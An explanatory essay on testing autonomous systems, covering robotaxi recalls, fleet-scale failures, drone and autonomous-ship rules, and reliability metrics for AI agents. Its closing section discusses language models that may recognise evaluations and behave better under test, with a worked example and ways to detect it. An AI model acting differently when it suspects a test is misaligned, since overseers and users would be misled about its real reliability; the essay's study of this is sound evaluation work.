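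Such comparisons are rare. The closest published figure is probably from Waymo, whose pre-launch scenarios covered about three-quarters of the simulated collisions from its road tests. Waymo compiled those scenarios from several kinds of sources, so the figure doesn't measure what generative models can do.

Koopman expects generative AI to help with some rare combinations but not to solve the problem, because a statistical model is limited by its statistics. Koopman also warns that training on a newly found edge case doesn't always fix the fault.

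### Slowing down for something strange

A driver can be careful around a hazard they have never met before. Koopman once saw a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin to see. Driving between the two would have dragged the dog, and perhaps its owner, down the road.

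The strongest reply to the heavy-tail argument is that one rule, slowing whenever something is strange, protects a taxi against thousands of hazards that nobody listed. Slowing from 30 to 18 mph cuts the braking distance by 64 per cent, because that distance is proportional to the square of the speed.

Engineers can build part of this habit without machine learning. In the 2018 talk, Koopman described pairing the complicated driving software with a much simpler program that checks it. The checker uses a defined region of safe operation, such as having enough clear road to stop in, and triggers a safety response when the vehicle leaves that region. It doesn't need to identify an object ahead as a mattress or a cow, but the sensors do need to detect the object, so the checker would not have helped with the leash.

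The other approach is to detect input unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution input. If engineers train a taxi on dry roads and rainy ones, a frozen road is far from both kinds of example. A damp road lies between them, and the taxi may treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A detector can measure how far a new situation is from the nearest examples and raise an alarm beyond some distance. Koopman says that without a detector, learned systems tend to be over-confident in the situations least like their training data.

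Mühlenstädt and Bause built a neural network that could serve this purpose for traffic scenes. It turns each scene's graph into a list of 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar lists and an unusual scene gets a list unlike the others. They trained it to recognise two slightly altered copies of the same scene as a pair. The copies had small changes to speeds and distances and were missing a few relations.

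This method should be good at picking out rare combinations of road users, but it can't detect features that the graph leaves out, such as a leash or a flooded road. The network is also trained to ignore small changes in speed and distance, which sometimes matter. In one case, a few hundredths of a second determined whether Autoware hit a right-turning car. Mühlenstädt and Bause used the network to compare sets of recorded and simulated scenes, not to warn a moving vehicle.

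A warning system on the road would also have to raise very few false alarms during ordinary driving. Suppose a taxi meets a dangerous surprise once in 100,000 miles. At an average of 20 mph, that is 18 million seconds of driving. A detector that gives one false alarm every 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, would give 180 false alarms for each real surprise. If the taxi stopped every time, and one in ten surprises would otherwise have caused a crash, the stops would cause more crashes than they prevented if more than one in 1,800 of them led to a crash.

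### When stopping is dangerous

An unnecessary stop causes a delay of a few seconds on a quiet street but can kill somebody on a motorway. Suppose a taxi stops in its lane just past a bend, and the driver of a lorry doing 25 m/s (56 mph) first sees it from 80 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, 42.5 metres remain, and the lorry must brake at 7.4 m/s² to stop in that distance, which is more than most loaded lorries can manage.

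A taxi should also keep moving if it is on a railway crossing, in front of an ambulance, or on a road that is filling with water. To choose a better place to stop, it has to interpret surroundings that have just confused it. A tester could at least check this choice by putting an unfamiliar object beyond a railway crossing and failing any taxi that stops on the rails.

Once the taxi has stopped, it usually contacts a person at a remote centre for instructions. Koopman regards these assistants as essential to safety and thinks robotaxis couldn't operate in general use without them. Remote help fails if the taxi doesn't detect that it needs help, if the assistant misreads the scene or makes another mistake, or if there isn't enough time. An assistant may need tens of seconds to work out what is going on, so remote help can get a taxi past a strange roadblock but is nearly useless when the taxi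 is about to hit something.

Remote help also depends on taxis needing it at different times. If a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights, hundreds may need help at once. With 1,000 stopped taxis, 20 assistants and two minutes for each request, the last taxi would be stopped for 100 minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection. If vehicles are tested one at a time, they can pass every scenario on the list without revealing this problem.

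## Failures on the road after testing, and what followed

Driverless taxis have failed while in public service, and their makers then had to explain the failures. The table lists five failures with a detailed public record. The first involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and the rest involved Waymo.

| Failure | Inside the ODD? | Common, rare or new? |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi runs over a pedestrian and drags her, October 2023 | Yes, an ordinary city street | A rare sequence of familiar events |
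| Taxis pass stopped school buses, from September 2025 | Yes | Common on school days |
| Taxis stop in the road during a power cut, December 2025 | Yes | One dark traffic light is familiar, but a third of a city without power is rare |
| A taxi enters a flooded stretch of road, April 2026 | Yes, until Waymo narrowed the ODD that day | Uncommon but foreseeable |
| Taxis enter closed motorway roadworks, April and May 2026 | Yes, Waymo's taxis were using motorways | Common |

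The companies' recall reports don't describe how they tested the software for these situations beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests left a situation out, made it too easy, or missed the fault by chance.

### The pedestrian in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi pulled away from a traffic light with a human-driven Nissan beside it. A woman was walking across the far side of the junction against the signal. She crossed the taxi's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi.

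Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the timing from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing, with the taxi at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane, with the taxi at about 13.5 mph and accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead, with the taxi at 18.4 mph |
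| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It moves off again and drags her about 20 feet |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

According to the braking formula, the taxi needed to brake at about 5.2 m/s² to stop short of the woman when she entered its lane. When the software commanded braking half a second later, the taxi needed more than 15 m/s², about twice what the brakes in the UN's driver model can deliver.

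The taxi had been tracking her for more than half a minute, and a careful driver who saw somebody stranded in the next lane would probably have slowed down before she entered the taxi's lane. The same kind of anticipation was at issue in Santa Monica. A test that began when she entered the lane might have classed the collision as excusable, because a human who took 0.75 seconds to react would also have hit her. California law also requires drivers to slow for a person on a crossing, as Koopman points out, but the taxi more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane.

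The dragging is harder to excuse. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and directed the taxi to pull over out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition, or stable stop. Remote staff connected only after the taxi had started moving. It stopped when the woman's legs made a wheel slip, and could otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

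Cruise estimated that a collision with this fault and a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company driving the 50,000 miles that California now requires before driverless testing would have at most a 0.5 per cent chance of encountering one. But testers didn't need to wait for such a collision, because the required behaviour is simple (stay still after hitting a person) and engineers can stage the collision with a dummy.

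Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that a vehicle running the new version would have stayed still. The update changed how vehicles responded after a collision, but did not address the late braking or the acceleration towards the crossing. US regulators had opened their investigation to find out whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025), the regulators examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, but closed the case without deciding whether they were, because Cruise had ceased operations.

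California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. Cruise reports that one reason the state gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning. A regulator that relies on a company to report its own failures can't leave a permit in place if it no longer trusts those reports.

### School buses, roadworks and a flood

The school bus failures began with an unrelated software change. A release dated 20 August 2025 altered how Waymo's taxis predicted other road users' intentions. The taxis also have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, which include public and school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that, with the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as being in somebody's way, and the taxi drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

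In Atlanta, a Waymo taxi came out of a side street and turned across the front of a stopped bus, close to children getting off, according to NHTSA. In Austin, another drove past while a student was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). No taxi hit anyone. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

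Waymo's taxis also failed at roadworks, which are just as ordinary. On two days in April 2026, six taxis in Phoenix drove past signs closing a slip road and into motorway construction zones. The road authorities had planned these closures, so Waymo could have put them on its maps. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, says the system had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

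In 2015, Sivak and Schoettle warned that a computer might fail to recognise a flooded road. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi on a road with a 40 mph limit did detect water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles, with software dating back to March 2022. The fault may therefore have been present for four years before this incident.

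### Two reasonable rules that conflict

In three of these failures, two sensible rules conflicted and the software followed the wrong one. A taxi should stay stopped for a school bus, but it should also avoid blocking priority vehicles. It should keep out of roadworks, but it should also avoid other hazards on a motorway. After a crash it should often clear the lane, but not when someone is underneath the car.

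Testing one scenario at a time is unlikely to reveal failures that occur when scenarios combine. A taxi could pass a school bus test on an empty street, and a separate test of giving way to an ambulance, but still do the wrong thing when an ambulance comes up behind it at a stopped school bus. The Michigan driving test's 14 scenarios can be paired in 91 ways, and Mcity's 35 in 595. Testers don't need to stage every pair, and could start with those that require opposite responses, such as waiting and getting out of the way.

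### The power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's taxis correctly treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a taxi sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

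This time, too many taxis requested help at once. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that requests rose sharply at about 5 pm and that it suspended the service about an hour later. Between noon and 11 pm, its taxis in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes when they could not proceed without help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic. The local transport authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, so its figure probably counts stops rather than vehicles.

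People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports that stopped taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose 600 taxis each reach a dark signal every 20 minutes, and an assistant needs a minute for each request. If one taxi in five asks for help, six assistants can keep up. If every taxi asks, the company needs 30 assistants, and with 20 the queue grows by ten taxis a minute. Waymo declined to tell the city how many assistants it has for each vehicle.

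A test of one taxi at one dark signal would not have revealed this. A useful test would simulate the whole fleet, turn off every signal in a district, and count how many taxis wait more than two minutes. It would also need to model how the taxis affect one another, since Stanford CIS describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to notify its vehicles that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests.

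### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

Liu and colleagues claim that over 90 per cent of autonomous-vehicle crashes happen in ordinary conditions, citing Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024). That figure does not appear in the study's text. The study reports that about 5 per cent of the crashes happened at roadworks or where an earlier incident had disrupted traffic, and that 1.8 per cent involved inattention or poor driving. The claim probably comes from subtracting both from the total, which leaves about 93 per cent.

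The same subtraction leaves 79 per cent of human drivers' crashes, so most of those are also ordinary by this definition. The definition is generous because it ignores the weather, although 27 per cent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes happened when the sky wasn't clear. "Inattention" is also a category made for people, and a crash report is unlikely to describe software that brakes late as inattentive.

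The data also include fewer crashes of driverless vehicles than the claim suggests. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved level 2 assistance. The other 1,099 involved level 4 vehicles, some of which a person was driving at the time. Of the level 4 vehicles that ran into the back of human-driven ones, 72 per cent were in manual mode.

Even a correct figure would leave open how dangerous unusual conditions are per mile, as noted earlier. If a share *c* of crashes and a share *m* of miles occur in unusual conditions, the risk per mile there, compared with elsewhere, is

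relative risk = [*c* / (1 − *c*)] × [(1 − *m*) / *m*]

Disrupted sites accounted for 5 per cent of crashes. If they also made up 1 per cent of the miles driven, the crash risk per mile was 5.2 times as high there as elsewhere. If they made up 10 per cent, the risk was about half as high as elsewhere. Abdel-Aty and Ding don't have the mileage data to calculate the actual risk.

For human drivers, only 1.3 per cent of crashes happened at disrupted sites. A higher share for autonomous vehicles would not by itself show that they handle roadworks worse than people do, though Waymo's recall makes that plausible. If software had 80 per cent fewer crashes than people on ordinary roads and the same number at disrupted sites, the share at disrupted sites would rise from 1.3 to 6.2 per cent without any of those sites becoming more dangerous.

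The study's matched comparison has the same limit. It gives odds 5.25 times as high for autonomous vehicles at dawn or dusk, but it compares crashes with other crashes. It can therefore suggest where to look for weaknesses, but it can't show how often the vehicles crash at those times.

The recalls are a better reason than the 90 per cent figure for testing ordinary situations, because they identify specific ones, such as a stopped bus and a row of cones, that the software handled badly in vehicles already carrying the public.

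### Whether a pass survives new software

If a Waymo taxi had passed a test involving a stopped school bus in July 2025, the result would have been out of date by October, even though the car, its sensors and the streets it drove on were the same.

The usual protection is regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work:

1. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same library of scenarios, several times each.
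2. They list every case that the old version passed and the new one fails.
3. They compare the runs that both versions passed, looking for changes such as later braking or a shorter wait.
4. They explain each deterioration, and fix it or justify it, before releasing the new version.

Whether this works depends on the details of the test. Waymo's taxis sometimes stopped for the bus and then drove on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If a test ended as soon as the taxi stopped, both versions would pass. The test has to continue until the bus turns off its lights and folds in its stop arm, and some runs need to include another vehicle that the taxi might seem to be blocking.

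Testing the new version also requires far more runs than the three in the Michigan test. If the new version drove off too soon in 2 per cent of encounters, an engineer would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault.

Companies can limit the harm from what their tests miss by releasing software in stages. Cruise put its new collision software on its supervised test fleet first, and Waymo spread its school bus fix over 12 days. Suppose each taxi meets one stopped school bus a week, and a new version wrongly passes one in 100. Releasing it to 3,000 taxis would cause about 30 violations in the first week. Releasing it to only 100 would cause about one on average, with a 37 per cent chance of none, and the company would need three weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A staged release in July would hardly test how the software handles school buses, because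 most schools are closed.

### After the school bus fix

Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November 2025, but school officials reported at least three incidents after that date, according to The Washington Times (2025). Austin's school district said that five of its 19 recorded violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those taxis may still have been running the old software, but that can't explain the incidents after 17 November.

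One later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight in Austin, a taxi stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus.

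No change to the rule about blocking priority vehicles would have prevented this. The assistant made the mistake, so testing the taxi's software alone would not have found it. A company could also test its assistants by sending them recorded scenes with stopped buses and counting the wrong answers.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had come after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The rate of incidents may still have fallen, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks have passed since then. If there had been 20 incidents before the fix and 25 after, the weekly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs the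 number of incidents per school bus encountered and the cause of each incident.

Incidents that continue for a year after the recall show that it didn't end the problem. In the recall report, the company states that it has updated every vehicle, but only new tests and road data can show whether the vehicles now behave properly.

### Narrowing the ODD while a fix is under way

An operator can keep its taxis away from situations they can't handle. On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its taxis from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed its report. After the incidents at roadworks, it restricted motorway driving. It began to lift that restriction on 25 June, nine days after it started installing new software.

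Restricting service is often the best first response, because a company can do it within hours and without knowing exactly what went wrong. But it works only as well as the company can predict the hazard, and a forecast won't help with a burst water main. Waymo had already restricted motorway driving after the April incidents in Phoenix. It lifted those limits after improving how its fleet dealt with closures, and in May its Bay Area taxis drove between the cones.

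Austin's schools wanted the same remedy and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its software fix was sufficient. It would have lost far more rides by stopping at those hours than it did by avoiding flood-prone roads. Even so, once taxis with the new software had passed stopped school buses, a temporary limit around schools would have been the more careful choice.

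### Which changes need new approval

Regulators tend to ask for new approval when a company changes where it drives or what vehicle it uses. In August 2026, for example, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Waymo has argued that an established operator should not have to repeat one of the state's steps, a 30-day attestation of road experience, each time it expands its operational design domain (the conditions its vehicles are designed to drive in).

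Waymo's argument about small expansions is reasonable. If its taxis already drive on one side of a street, another month of experience adds little evidence about the other side. But the August 2025 software release, which changed neither the streets nor the vehicle, caused more trouble around school buses than adding a few streets probably would have.

Requiring approval for every release would delay repairs, so a regulator could rely on the common test suggested earlier. The company would run each version on the test and report any scenario that had gone from a pass to a fail. If there were none, it could release the version immediately. If the school bus result got worse, the regulator would have to agree before the release. The company could release an urgent fix first and send the evidence within days.

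### Monitoring vehicles in service

The UN rules of June 2026 require monitoring after approval, which makers can use to check each claim in a safety case.

Suppose a company claims that its taxis wrongly pass no more than one stopped school bus in 10,000. If the fleet meets 3,000 stopped buses in a week and wrongly passes three, the claim is almost certainly false, since the chance of three or more would be about 0.4 per cent if it were true. Deaths are too rare to provide evidence that quickly, so it makes sense to monitor mistakes that come before harm.

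US federal reporting concentrates on crashes. The system must have been engaged at the time of the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the requirements for an ADS as of May 2026:

| Deadline | Crashes that companies must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after learning of the crash | A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck |
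| The 15th of the next month | Other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the ADS vehicle was the only one involved, or it struck another vehicle or object |

A vehicle can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if its braking contributed to a collision between two other vehicles. NHTSA decided not to require companies to report near misses because of the extra work involved. It describes the reporting system as an early warning that helps it decide what to investigate, and it plans to turn the order that requires these reports into a permanent rule.

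Of the five failures here, only Cruise's clearly involved a reportable crash. Waymo found its first known school bus incident through its own monitoring, but NHTSA opened its investigation because of media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The January incident is well documented because the bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. Without a requirement to report serious traffic violations, regulators depend on outside evidence such as this footage, or on the company deciding that its vehicles have a defect, which it must report even if there has been no crash.

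A short list of reportable violations would close much of this gap without requiring a report of every near miss. It could include passing a stopped school bus, entering a closed road and blocking an emergency vehicle. California already collects data on stops of two minutes or more in which a vehicle can't proceed without help. The public learned the number of these stops during the power cut from that data, although Waymo had at first claimed that the number was confidential.

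### Turning an incident into a test case

A failure on the road gives engineers a scenario that they know can happen. To turn one of the school bus incidents into a test, they could proceed as follows:

1. Reconstruct the event from the taxi's recordings, including what the software predicted the bus and nearby vehicles would do.
2. Run the faulty version in a simulation of the event until it makes the same mistake. If it never does, the simulation lacks something important.
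3. Replace the exact values with ranges. The bus could be ahead, oncoming or on a side street, and the stop could last ten seconds or two minutes, with or without a vehicle waiting behind the taxi.
4. Write the pass rule, which here is to stay stopped until the lights are off and the stop arm is in.
5. Test the repaired version on new values from those ranges as well as on the original event.
6. Keep the scenario permanently and run it on every later release.

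The third and fifth steps guard against a repair that works only on one street in Atlanta. The second step can take time, as it did for Cruise, which spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out in what situations its taxis might drag someone again.

Other companies could use the same scenario if they knew enough to rebuild it. When Liu and colleagues found the error that left Autoware stuck at a roundabout, they reported it on a public website. Waymo explained the faulty reasoning in its report on the school buses well enough for a competitor to write a test, but it left the cause blank in its reports on the flood and the roadworks.

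## Tests of everyday behaviour in other AI systems

The tests described so far need a bounded domain, a list of common situations in it, a pass rule, and a setting realistic enough for the results to apply after deployment. Tests of drones and autonomous ships can meet all four conditions, although the rules for these machines rely less on staged tests than on limits to where and how they operate. AI agents that do office work have a much less bounded domain, which also makes the other three conditions harder to meet.

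### Drones and the space around them

In the US, most commercial drones can't fly out of their operator's sight without an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed general rules for such flights. The final version is due by 7 December 2026 and was still under government review at the start of the month, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a senior transport official said the final version will closely follow the proposal.

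Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that makers would show compliance with consensus standards and receive an "airworthiness acceptance" instead of a full certificate. The proposal doesn't set a common flying exam, so the industry committees that write the standards would decide much of what a drone has to demonstrate. The official wanted to avoid detailed rules because they could tie the agency to technology that soon goes out of date.

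Much of the protection would come from operating limits. Drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. In the earlier risk formula (exposure × chance of a crash × severity), operating limits reduce exposure, while tests measure the chance of a crash. Suppose a drone would come close to a light aircraft once in 10,000 hours with no height limit, but once in 200,000 hours if it stayed below 400 feet. The limit would reduce the risk as much as making the drone 20 times better at avoiding aircraft, and an inspector could check from a flight log whether the drone had complied. Testers would still have to find out whether the drone stays within its limits in a strong gust or when it loses its satellite signal.

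The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. AVweb lists exceptions, including aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and flights over the most densely populated areas. The rule would make the drone's task much easier to test, because a radio signal is easier to detect than a small plane against a hillside. But the human pilot would have to spot the drone, and a pilot flying at 50 m/s who first notices one 300 metres ahead has six seconds to avoid it. A drone could pass every test based on this rule and still collide with a crop-sprayer that has no transmitter. The FAA reopened its consultation on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

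### Ships that must detect their own limits

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives a planned date of 2032 for a compulsory version. Countries will gather experience with the voluntary code first, but they can adopt the compulsory one before they finish, according to *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the ship certification company DNV.

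IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* works much like a safety case. The applicant gives the country that registers the ship a description of the ship and its risks, and the two agree on criteria and a test plan. The plan should cover high-risk functions, conditions at the edge of what the ship can handle, equipment faults, and inputs that are wrong or arrive at the wrong time. Once the individual systems have passed their tests and the country has accepted any simulation results, it can issue a provisional certificate for trials in a stated area and period. The code recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale trial, but not as a replacement for one.

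Each ship has an operational envelope, which describes what the whole ship can do and its limits, and each of its autonomous systems has its own operational design domain (ODD). If fog blinds a camera but the radar can do the job alone, the camera is outside its ODD while the ship is still within its envelope. A ship that leaves its envelope must enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance, and testers must be able to check how it enters and leaves that state.

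The limits can cover wind, waves, visibility and traffic. One example in the code is a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles. If that number is five, the applicant doesn't have to show that the ship can navigate among 20, only that it detects the sixth and responds safely. The limit therefore replaces many tests in heavy traffic with a few at the boundary. These tests are very important because a ship that miscounts will continue into traffic in which nobody has tested it.

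The code's chapter on navigation requires ships to be able to follow the international collision regulations and act in good time, but it contains no list of encounters and no numerical pass mark. The general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, which leaves as much to the assessor's judgement as the "competent and careful driver" standard does for road vehicles. A common list of encounters would not be hard to start, because the collision regulations already distinguish between overtaking, crossing and meeting head-on.

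The code is stricter than California's rules for robotaxis in two respects. It calls for another survey after a software update that may affect the stability, security or compatibility of any software system. Under the code, a country may also need to review its approval when a remote control centre that handles one ship takes on a second. Before the power cut in San Francisco, a similar review for robotaxis would have raised the question of how many remote assistants Waymo needed.

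The new international safety code for autonomous ships requires a human master to remain responsible for the ship and able to intervene, even from the shore. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, working from a draft, argues that this seems to contradict the code's definition of autonomy as operation without human intervention. The requirement also means that testers have to test the handover to the master, since a ship that sails well alone can still run aground if the master needs five minutes to understand a situation and has only two.

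### AI agents and an open domain

The AI agents now common in offices combine a language model, which reads and writes text, with tools that let it act. A shop's agent might answer customers, look up orders and issue refunds. Its domain is open because a customer can type anything, including a complaint about three orders at once or a false claim that the manager has already agreed to a refund.

The shop can still limit what the agent does. If the refund tool blocks any payment over $100, the agent can't issue a larger one, whatever the customer types. Like the drone's height limit, this works even in situations nobody predicted. It doesn't prevent bad advice, because the agent can give that without using a tool.

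A shop testing a customer-service agent can easily list common situations from its records of what customers have asked. It is harder to predict from the tested requests how the agent will handle others. When one car cuts in front of another, testers can measure how close the situation is to a tested one in metres and metres per second, but they have no such measure for two refund requests. A small change of wording that makes no difference to a person may still change what the agent does.

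Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* to test this kind of work. An agent for a shop or an airline has to follow a written policy, use the company's tools, and talk to a customer played by a second language model. The agent passes if the company's final records match those a correct agent would have left and the customer received any information the task called for. This is easy to score, but like a no-collision rule it can pass bad behaviour, since an agent could reach the right records after telling the customer something untrue. The simulated customer has the same weakness as a simulated driver, because real people may be angrier, vaguer or more devious than the model that plays them.

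### Right once and right every time

*τ-bench* also measures whether an agent succeeds on every one of several tries at the same task. If the tries are independent, an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance (0.95⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. The same calculation applies to the three runs in the Michigan driving test.

This assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. These two invented agents each handle 100 kinds of request and have the same average:

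| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on each try | 95% on every kind | 100% on 95 kinds, 0% on five |
| Average score on one try | 95% | 95% |
| Average score for eight in a row | 66% | 95% |

If all the requests are equally common, both agents make 500 mistakes in 10,000 requests. The score for eight in a row therefore shows what kind of mistakes they make, not which of them will do more harm. The shop can send the five kinds of request that Agent B handles badly to human staff, which amounts to narrowing its ODD. Agent A may fail on any request, so the shop could instead have it draft each decision three times and act only on a decision that appears in at least two drafts. If the errors are independent, no more than 0.7 per cent of requests would then end in a wrong action.

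In the 2024 results, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks on a single try, but fewer than 25 per cent on all eight tries. If it had had the same chance of success on every task and each try had been independent, it would have completed only 2 per cent on all eight. It was therefore dependable on some tasks and very unreliable on others, which makes its failures more like Agent B's than the fall from 61 to 25 per cent suggests. Agents have improved a lot since then, but we still can't tell Agent A from Agent B by their average scores on one try.

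Success eight times in a row is the more natural measure when a job has eight steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. An agent that gets each step of an eight-step expense claim right 95 per cent of the time will get about a third of its claims wrong, unless it corrects its own errors.

### Questions that are easy for people

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models from leading developers 544 questions that people find straightforward. They were testing whether everyday questions would be too easy for the best models, which could prove famous theorems by late 2026. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

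The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86 per cent. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time would give four right answers in a row 89 per cent of the time if its errors were independent, so scattered errors would account for most of the fall. The five resemble Agent A in that they got at least one right answer in every family, but few families could be ruled safe in advance.

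The gap between occasional and consistent success was at least 7.6 percentage points for every model, and the worst model's gap was 80.1 points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Perception errors matter for agents that work by looking at a computer screen, because misreading a tick box can send a form to the wrong place.

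Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so the exam concentrates on weak spots, as importance sampling does. Nobody has the weights to correct for this, so the 86 per cent figure does not estimate how reliable the models are in ordinary use. The exam is more useful for comparing models and finding faults. The team has published only about a fifth of the questions, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the rest.

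### Systems that may recognise a test

Testers can usually assume that a vehicle won't behave differently because it is taking a driving test. But in 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The cars did this only because engineers had deliberately programmed them to.

Some language models show signs of recognising an evaluation, though nobody programmed them to. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in the model's system card, found more of these signs than before, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). For example, a model's written reasoning might include a remark that a task looks artificial. Such a remark doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result, and a model may pick up on the same clues without mentioning them.

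If an agent behaves differently when it classifies a task as a test, the effect on its score can be large. Suppose an agent acts properly 99 per cent of the time when it classifies a task as a test, and 95 per cent of the time otherwise. If it classifies 80 per cent of test tasks as tests, but only 1 per cent of real ones, it will fail to act properly in 1.8 per cent of test tasks and about 5 per cent of real ones.

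| | Share of tasks it takes for tests | Acts properly | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the test | 80% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| In use | 1% | 95.0% | 5.0% |

The agent fails almost three times as often in use as in the test. Repeating each task eight times, or adding thousands more of the same kind, would only measure the test failure rate of 1.8 per cent more precisely. The error arises because the test setting differs from the real one, as it does when a driving simulator leaves out the delay in the real brakes.

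Testers can make the setting more realistic by building tasks from real requests, with the customers' names removed. But a replayed conversation has the same flaw as a replayed drive, because the recorded customer can't respond to anything new the agent says. Testers can also compare the tasks on which a model showed signs of suspecting a test with similar tasks on which it showed none. If it behaved worse when it showed none, the overall score is probably too high. The most direct check is to review a random sample of the agent's real work after deployment. With the figures above, 500 reviewed cases would contain about 25 failures rather than the nine expected from the test, a difference too large to be due to chance.
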